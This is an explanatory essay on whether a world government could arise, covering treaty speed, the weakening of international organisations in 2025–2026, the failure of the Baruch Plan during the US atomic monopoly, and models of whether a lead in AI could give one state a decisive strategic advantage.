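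The fast treaties also required less of countries, or gave them more in return. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower much wanted to do, and it created no organisation. The slower Law of the Sea Convention covered fishing, shipping, coastal limits and seabed mining in one package, so a dispute over any part could delay the rest. Industrial countries disliked the mining rules so much that governments rewrote them in 1994, just before the convention took effect.

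A visible danger also helped speed up the Montreal Protocol, which was agreed in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. It mattered at least as much that chemical companies expected to sell substitutes and that poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. The coronavirus pandemic killed millions of people, but governments didn't reach agreement as quickly, so a disaster doesn't by itself overcome a dispute about who gives up what.

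None of the fast cases gave anyone the power to coerce a great power. The UN Charter came closest, but for the veto. The atomic energy agency inspects some civilian sites in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but only those that each state offers. (A much more ambitious plan for atomic energy had failed in the late 1940s.)

The Montreal Protocol went further than the others by allowing a binding majority vote. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind everyone. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The other parties put conditions on its trade in them, and foreign donors paid to close the factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. So a treaty can change what a great power does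 if compliance is cheap and somebody else will pay for it. But Russia could have left the protocol, and its security did not depend on these chemicals.

The High Seas Treaty is both slow and weak. It lets its parties create protected areas in the two-thirds of the ocean that belong to no country, but a party that objects to a decision can opt out on certain grounds. According to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*, the parties have not yet decided how to monitor and enforce the areas, and they cannot approve any before their second conference. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) notes that four days after the treaty took effect, an American agency finalised a rule to speed up permits for mining the seabed beyond the country's own waters. The Law of the Sea Convention set up an authority to control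 such mining, but the United States never joined the convention.

### Has the authority of international organisations grown?

The best-known measurements come from the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, who with several colleagues coded the rules of 76 international organisations for every year from 1950 to 2010. They distinguish two ways states can give up control. *Delegation* means letting a body independent of governments, such as a secretariat or a court, prepare decisions or settle disputes. *Pooling* means that governments still decide, but no single government can block the result.

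Delegation rose substantially over those sixty years, much of it after the Cold War, while pooling rose far less. Governments have thus been fairly willing to hand work to international officials but have mostly kept their vetoes. A world government would need a great deal of both delegation and pooling, and pooling would let other countries overrule a great power.

The scores record formal rules, so they can miss what happens when a strong member ignores the rules or keeps an institution from working. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was one of the most powerful courts that states have ever accepted, and its rulings on trade disputes were binding in practice. Every member had to consent to the appointment of its judges. In 2017 the United States began refusing to approve new ones because it believed the judges had exceeded their powers. By December 2019 too few were left to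 hear an appeal, even though the formal rules had not changed.

International organisations also close more often than people tend to assume. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that, of more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, over a third had ceased to exist by 2015. In a 2018 article, Julia Gray judged just over half of the international economic organisations she studied to be alive, about a tenth dead and nearly two-fifths "zombies", which still exist but make little or no progress towards their goals. Many of the bodies in both studies were small or regional, so applying these rates to the United Nations would exaggerate the danger to it. The findings still count against the idea that institutions steadily accumulate power once founded.

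### Withdrawals and unpaid bills, 2025–2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* (2026) reports that the 66 include the UN climate convention and the scientific panel on climate change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes the bodies as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The US exit from the World Health Organization took effect two weeks later.

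One study counted only about 200 withdrawals by all countries between 1945 and 2014. That figure is not quite comparable with the 66 withdrawals the United States has ordered, because withdrawing from a UN body can simply mean ending participation or funding, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*. A later president could also reverse much of the withdrawal. The United States has already left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined it twice, and it is due to leave again at the end of 2026. It has kept its seat on the Security Council and its membership of the atomic energy agency. The bodies it is leaving mostly had little power over it, so the direct loss of authority is smaller than one might expect from the number of withdrawals.

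Other countries have been leaving treaties too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026. They felt more threatened than when they had accepted the ban, and nothing prevented them from dropping it.

Large states also have power over institutions because they fund them. The UN cannot tax anyone, and the United States and China account for 42 per cent of its regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and that some 2,900 posts were lost. The peacekeeping budget fell by 10 per cent, to $5.1 billion. Together, the two budgets equal about a dollar for each person on Earth. Chase-Dunn and Inoue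 suggested watching the budgets of global bodies for early signs of a world government, and these two are shrinking.

Even the smaller budget depends on members paying what they owe. By October 2026 they still owed $1.46 billion of the regular budget, more than 90 per cent of it due from one state, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). That was down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. The United States had paid $725 million in September but still owed over $4 billion in all, including peacekeeping. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but it keeps any Security Council seat and veto it has.

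The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be the more worrying case for anyone who hopes to control a technology through inspections, because unpaid contributions weakened its inspectorate without anyone repealing or leaving the treaty. In November 2026, it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). As of October, the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution, and the unpaid €13.6 million was about two-thirds of the shortfall. The organisation had used up its reserve and planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large stocks of undeclared weapons.

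### Speed and authority

An institution can act within days if it already has the power and its strongest members agree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. No state had to ratify anything, because all had accepted the Council's authority when they joined the United Nations. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the measure, but all supported it.

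The time needed to found an institution is therefore a poor guide to the time needed to give it power. Great powers that want the same thing can bring a treaty into force in one to four years, which is fast enough to matter on most forecasts for AI. But they have never given a global body the means to enforce decisions on them, so there is no historical precedent for how long that would take.

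## Why did the atomic bomb not lead to a world government?

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in return for a system of international control in which no great power could veto its own punishment. That summer a majority of Americans told pollsters that the United Nations should become a world government. The four years between the first American atomic test, in July 1945, and the first Soviet one, in August 1949, provide the best historical evidence on whether a world government could form by agreement or by force. All states had a new reason to fear war and might have agreed to unite, and the United States might have used its monopoly on a revolutionary weapon to impose itself on the rest.

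### The American plan

Proposals for international control are older than the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Early in 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a policy, and consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it.

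*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, argued that a treaty merely outlawing the bomb was unlikely to work. Inspections could not make such a treaty safe, because a reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for weapons, and inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. If nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, finding one in national hands would prove a violation.

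Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, show that the plan also prepared for its own possible collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no side would have them all if governments seized those on their own soil. Deudney's later theory of mutual restraint has a similar aim. The plan's reliance on "denaturing", adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, was weaker. Other scientists criticised the idea at once, and it has never worked as the committee hoped.

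Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but limited its ownership to activities dangerous to world security. The Authority would license and inspect the rest, and its staff would have free access to every country.

Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, which he wanted the treaty to fix for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto a penalty. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

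The system would take effect in stages. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would release its technical knowledge gradually, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan that reversed this order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
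|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms keep much of the mining | States keep everything |
| Inspection | Authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | The same, with a survey of raw materials early on | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | No automatic penalties | Fixed penalties and no veto | Each state punishes violations under its own law; the veto stays |
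| American bombs | US transfers its atomic programme to the Authority in stages | US gives them up once control works | US destroys them within three months |

On paper, Baruch's Authority would have been a world government with power in a single field, but it would have had no forces of its own. Acheson, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they did not need the Security Council's permission for that. Until the last stage, the only atomic bombs available to enforce the treaty would have been American, so the plan offered no way to enforce the rules on the United States while it was still armed.

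### Why the two sides could not agree

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention ended the plan's chances, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Token talks continued into 1948.

Soviet diplomacy had softened slightly before the vote. The historian David Holloway describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. Holloway does not think this means that either man expected or even wanted an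 agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

American support was doubtful too. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Oppenheimer's group believed in its scheme, so *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* goes too far in claiming that those who drafted the plan quietly intended it to clear the way for both countries' weapons programmes. The claim fits the later stages better. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had lost whatever hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the United States would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because it had brought its own troops home so quickly and Soviet troops remained a threat in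 Europe.

Even two sincere governments would have struggled over which steps should come first. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips: American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress. Baruch's proposed survey would have made it give up the first while the United States kept its bombs, factories and overseas bases. If the Americans had then lost interest, they would have given up very little. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite problem, because the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

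Inspection created a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked those plants. Stalin also had political reasons for keeping the country closed to foreigners. He could not rely on the United Nations to be neutral, because the United States and its allies dominated it, as the vote of ten to none confirmed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

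Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They list Stalin dying in 1945 and a rough balance of conventional and nuclear power among the changes that might have saved it. The second counts against the idea that a monopoly makes agreement easier, because two countries with similar arsenals can disarm in equal steps, while a country with bombs and a country without them have nothing equivalent to exchange.

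### A popular movement that also wanted to keep the bomb

Public support for world government was widespread but weak. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled the armed forces of all nations, including their own, and 24 per cent were against it. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, and the newspaper columnist Dorothy Thompson joined Einstein in calling for an immediate world state. But the main American organisation, the United World Federalists, formed in 1947 and had only about 47,000 members two years later, or roughly one American in 3,200.

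In 1949, more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives and about twenty senators sponsored resolutions that would have made it a basic aim of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation with limited powers to keep the peace. Committees held hearings, but neither chamber passed a resolution. The Korean War broke out in June 1950, and several state legislatures that had endorsed a world federation withdrew their support.

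Answering a poll about a hypothetical government committed no one to anything, and the same public was reluctant to share the bomb. In a poll taken shortly after Hiroshima, about seven in ten Americans wanted their country to keep the secret of the bomb, and only about one in seven wanted the Security Council to control it. Many people thought there was a single secret to protect. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial, but they changed few minds. World government was never a public issue in the Soviet bloc, so even a much stronger American movement could have swayed only one of the two governments whose consent mattered.

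### What the monopoly was worth

In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law governing American atomic energy, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". He said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

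| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The arsenal was tiny for most of the American nuclear monopoly. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. Air force planners had estimated in September 1945 that a war against another great power would take at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, considered these figures excessive, but the United States did not have even the lower number until 1949. The entire 1949 arsenal had less than a third of the explosive power of the largest American hydrogen bomb test, in 1954.

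Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 9,700 pounds, close to the limit of what a B-29 bomber could carry, according to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*. Only specially modified aircraft could drop atomic bombs, and the air force had about thirty of them in 1948. These aircraft could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States, so they depended on bases in countries such as Britain, which were within range of Soviet attack. Propeller-driven bombers were also vulnerable to the new jet fighters.

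In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed the current war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about thirty days. Assuming that every bomb reached its target, the committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, the committee concluded, although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

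The committee called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending" and expected atomic attacks to greatly reduce Allied losses in the rest of a war. But the Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost about 27 million people, so the prospect of losing a tenth as many was unlikely to make its leaders accept foreign rule.

The Soviet army gave Stalin a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons. American forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, while Soviet forces still numbered nearly 3 million in 1948. The United States could attack Soviet cities without facing nuclear retaliation, but it could not stop the Soviet army from overrunning its allies. Mearsheimer's exception for a state that can devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation therefore did not apply, even though only the United States had the bomb.

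The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little power in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to help him with the Soviets, and turned to international control when it did not. In June 1948 Stalin cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. The United States moved B-29s to Britain, though none of them could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade eleven months later. The bomb did not keep Stalin from starting the crisis, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport aircraft.

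### Burnham's empire and Russell's ultimatum

Some writers at the time believed that the US nuclear monopoly could unite the world. James Burnham, an American Trotskyist turned fierce anti-communist, published *The Struggle for the World* in 1947. In Jebari and Adler's summary, he predicted that either atomic weapons would destroy civilisation or a world empire would arise with an absolute monopoly on them. Burnham wanted that empire to be American, and proposed political union with Britain as an early step. He did not foresee that two hostile nuclear powers could deter each other for decades. Neither outcome has occurred in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, though a nuclear war could still destroy civilisation.

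In October 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation with sole control of atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join. He hoped a threat would be enough, but proposed going to war if the Soviet Union refused. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* says he believed war against the Soviet Union was the only way to achieve global government. His defenders reply that he wanted an ultimatum and expected it to succeed without a war.

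Russell's statements support both readings. In a private letter of May 1948, he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe in a war with the Soviet Union, and still thought the war would be worth fighting. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive war as a communist invention. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had favoured threatening war, that he had expected the Russians to give way, and that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. The evidence suggests that he sincerely preferred a peaceful surrender but accepted war as the alternative.

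Russell's expectation that Stalin would yield was probably wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional forces. Russell also did not know how few bombs the United States had, and an ultimatum in 1947 would have depended on Stalin not knowing this either.

### Why the United States did not try to rule the world

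The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation for American restraint, and it is nearly sufficient for 1945–47. By 1953, however, the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had probably about 120 and few means of delivering them to American cities. Soviet bombs could now reach Western Europe, but American nuclear superiority was still much more useful militarily than it had been during the monopoly. The United States nevertheless made no attempt to impose a world government, so a lack of bombs cannot be the whole reason.

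Occupying the Soviet Union would have been difficult however many bombs the United States had. In the 1860s, Piedmont had 100,000 troops in mainland southern Italy, which had a population of nearly seven million. At the same ratio, the roughly 175 million people of the Soviet Union would have required about 2.5 million soldiers, more than the entire American armed forces of 1948. The United States needed only to prevent others from building bombs, which would have taken fewer troops than occupation. It might have done so by destroying Soviet atomic plants whenever they appeared, but American intelligence knew too little about where the plants were.

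Public opinion ruled out a large war of choice in the first years after 1945, when voters wanted soldiers home and taxes lower. The influence of public opinion is harder to judge after the Berlin blockade and the outbreak of war in Korea, because the government might have persuaded an alarmed public to support more military action.

Moral objections also helped keep American leaders from starting a war with the Soviet Union, but did not stop them from preparing to kill millions of civilians if the Soviets started one. When Truman's advisers considered a preventive war in the spring of 1950, they objected that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and they doubted that it would make the Soviet Union surrender. Yet the United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and planned to attack seventy if war came.

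Many officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves compared American and Soviet industry to an automobile and an oxcart, and believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, American intelligence still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was much more accurate, even though they made it before anyone had tested a weapon. Soviet scientists had help from spies inside the American project and from the official technical history that the United States published in August 1945.

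American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, which made waiting seem safe, but this mistake probably did not deprive the United States of a chance to dominate the world. The arsenal did not reach the air force's minimum until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Had leaders known the true date in 1946, they might have built bombs faster or negotiated more seriously, but they would still have had only nine bombs that year. Nick Bostrom's general account of why a state might not use a decisive advantage addresses a different case, in which the state already has the means to dominate and must decide whether to do so.

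### How far one case can be generalised

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not keep other countries from catching up. The United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, but failed to stop the Soviet programme. Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, an ally, in 1946, and within months the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The monopoly fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage because the bomb could not be used to find hidden factories, defend allies or govern a conquered country.

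The case is evidence against the hope that mortal danger alone will make states agree to a world government. Leaders on both sides knew what the bomb could do, and the United States had officially proposed a remedy. But the danger was unequal while only one side had the bomb, and each government feared being cheated more than it feared a distant arms race. When the danger became more equal, the two sides still did not agree. Around 1960 the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could explain how to get the superpowers to join one.

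The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, so it cannot show how often such a monopoly would end without a world government. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they draw their lessons mainly from how people made decisions. The United States was also a war-weary democracy with powerful allies. Given the same four-year monopoly, Hitler or Stalin might have used even a small arsenal more ruthlessly. Before 1949, the United States lacked both the means to dominate the world and much desire to try, so we cannot tell whether inability or unwillingness stopped it.

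Nuclear weapons also reach diminishing returns unusually quickly. Once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, more bombs add little to its security, and a rival with a smaller arsenal can reach that point too. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would similarly stop adding to a country's strategic strength. Unlike the atomic bomb, a lead in AI might also help its holder find hidden facilities or administer territory.

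## Could a lead in AI make one state or project the government of the world?

The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs to dominate the Soviet Union. A lead in AI might matter more even if it were just as short, because AI can help build better AI, so the leader could move further ahead each month. To become a world government, a state or company would have to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. It would then have to use that advantage to make the strongest remaining states obey it, which it might be unable or unwilling to do.

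### The head start and the speed of the transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the *takeoff*, his term for the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If its length is in between, either outcome is possible.

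Bostrom looks at six technologies that mattered to both superpowers in the Cold War, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country lagged the first by between one month and five years, and by about two years on average. A lead of that length in AI would be longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

A leader could also win a takeoff that lasts longer than its head start. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of one year and a leader six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point at which its AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else working on it, and only three more to reach superintelligence. By then, its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

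Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it and R is the difficulty of improving it further. In one illustration, people's efforts alone would double I every 18 months, the system adds effort in proportion to its own ability, and R falls as I rises. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, but a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. A rival six months behind on the same curve would by then have reached only about four times the crossover level, so the leader would be about 260 times as capable. Even a one-month lead would produce a gap of about 40 to 1.

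Those gaps appear only because progress keeps getting faster. If AI instead doubled in ability every six months, a project six months behind would always be half as capable as the leader. Nobody knows whether each improvement will make the next one easier or harder. It is also unclear how much military or economic power a given gap in ability would give the leader.

Followers can normally save time by copying the leader, but Bostrom expects this to help them less once they are far behind, because they may no longer understand the leader's methods or have the equipment to use them. An AI project might also leak fewer secrets than a human organisation, because rivals cannot bribe or hire away copies of an AI system that all have the same goals.

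### Could a slower transition be enough?

Kokotajlo once argued that even a takeoff lasting several years could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He restates and corrects the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He thinks that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year technological lead over everyone else would have been enough to take over the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

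He wrongly assumed that a lead measured in time would last while progress sped up. Suppose a leader has 120 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a month, which puts the rival a year behind. If AI lets the rival discover 100 a month, the lead shrinks to about five weeks.

The leader's own research would speed up as well. If neither side shared anything, the lead would stay the same length, just as two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart while they accelerate. But a leading project probably makes only a small part of the discoveries it uses. Kokotajlo considered a case in which 90 per cent of them come from research open to everyone. Both projects then speed up mostly because of that open research, and the leader's secret discoveries put it ahead by less and less time. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as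 hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that a single company would probably gain one if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had criticised the original argument, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

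Christiano had given his reasons earlier in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, he wrote, it would still account for only a modest share of world output. After a thousandfold gain it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought AI would be exceptional only if change came fast and surprised people, for instance if AI research suddenly became worth more than almost everything else. The largest AI companies now spend many times a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller gain in productivity to reach the same share. Governments also watch them much more closely than in 2014.

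### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until others hardly mattered. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

A simple case shows how quickly a difference in growth could add up. Suppose that AI lets the United States, with its 25 per cent of world output, grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of American output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year. The United States would produce half of world output in less than five years. To produce 99 per cent, it would need a ratio of 99 to 1, which is 297 times the starting value, and this would take

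ln 297 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 24.5 years.

The American economy would by then be about 600 times its present size. Other countries would have strong reason to copy the technology behind this growth, and the table shows what would happen if they did.

| Growth in the rest of the world | American share after 10 years | American share after 25 years | When the share passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year throughout | 77% | 99% | After 24.5 years |
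| 20% a year throughout | 43% | 71% | After 71 years |
| 3% for five years, then 30% | 52% | 52% | Never |
| 3% for five years, then 40% until they have caught up | 42% | 25% | Never |

If others take five years to copy the leader's methods, the leader can grow to produce half of the world's output. To reach 99 per cent at these rates, it would have to keep its methods to itself for about 25 years.

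Davidson proposes a stronger mechanism, which works even if every country has the same technology. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who then produce more output. Growth would keep speeding up. He models a country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate in this model is proportional to its size, so the largest economy grows fastest.

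Suppose two economies do not trade with each other, and each grows at a rate proportional to its output. If one has 60 per cent of world output and starts by growing at 3 per cent a year, the other starts at 2 per cent. The larger economy has 69 per cent of world output after 20 years, 90 per cent after 31 and 99 per cent after 33. Most of the gap opens near the end, when growth is fastest. The larger economy is doubling about every 17 months when it reaches 90 per cent, and about every six weeks when it reaches 99. Davidson thinks an economy near the limits of technology might double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

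Trade makes countries' growth more like that of a single economy. If the rest of the world formed a trading bloc, it would have 75 per cent of world output and would outgrow an isolated United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely cut off the others. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States alone about 70 per cent. The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, now 1 to 3, because eight times a 25 per cent share would be more than the whole.

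Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. Assuming equal losses favours the leader, since a country that relied more on imports would lose more. He considers a gradual separation more plausible.

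Members of a bloc might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else, because the precedent could later be used against them. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. But Davidson thinks a common ideology could keep a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so any country that captured much of the rest would have a far larger economy than any today. If one country had 90 per cent of world output when this became possible, and countries claimed space in proportion to their output, it would keep 90 per cent of the resources even after the others had copied all its technology. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 per cent of output could seize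 nearly everything, and the others would have reason to stop it.

### Followers, copying and chips

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt existing technology. The same happens in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. OpenAI had kept most of its method secret, but Davidson thinks its announcement alone, which included a graph of how results improved with more computing, made such systems much easier to reproduce.

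That comparison covers only released products. A company that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders realised, but it would earn less money. To protect a lead this way, a country would have to stop all its companies from selling products that foreign competitors could learn from. It would also have to stop spies and hackers, and keep other countries from taking apart its robots and chips.

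Davidson expects the opposite to happen by default. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies could earn the most by selling AI services to businesses there. An American system might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The United States and its allies might make such an effort against authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized control of the American government and used obedient AI systems to run it might also make such an effort.

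If the leader in AI were American, it would also depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Allies could withhold supplies, and China could threaten the factories in Taiwan. This dependence would be a serious problem for a country trying to outgrow the world over 25 years, although the country would have time to build more factories at home. It would matter less in a fast takeoff, because chips already in American data centres would continue to work, and a project that could reach superintelligence in months through better software might not need new ones.

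### Would nuclear weapons still protect other states?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. The advantage would be decisive against the owner's most powerful rivals only if superintelligence could overcome their nuclear weapons.

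*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue its opponents in many kinds of conflict, for example with much better drones or a cyberattack that destroyed a country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would survive. A state with a *strategic monopoly* could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building defences that stopped any missiles fired in return.

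A world government needs authority over the strongest states, so subnuclear dominance would not be enough. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them could give orders to every state without nuclear weapons, it would have the largest empire in history, but the other eight nuclear states could still refuse to obey it.

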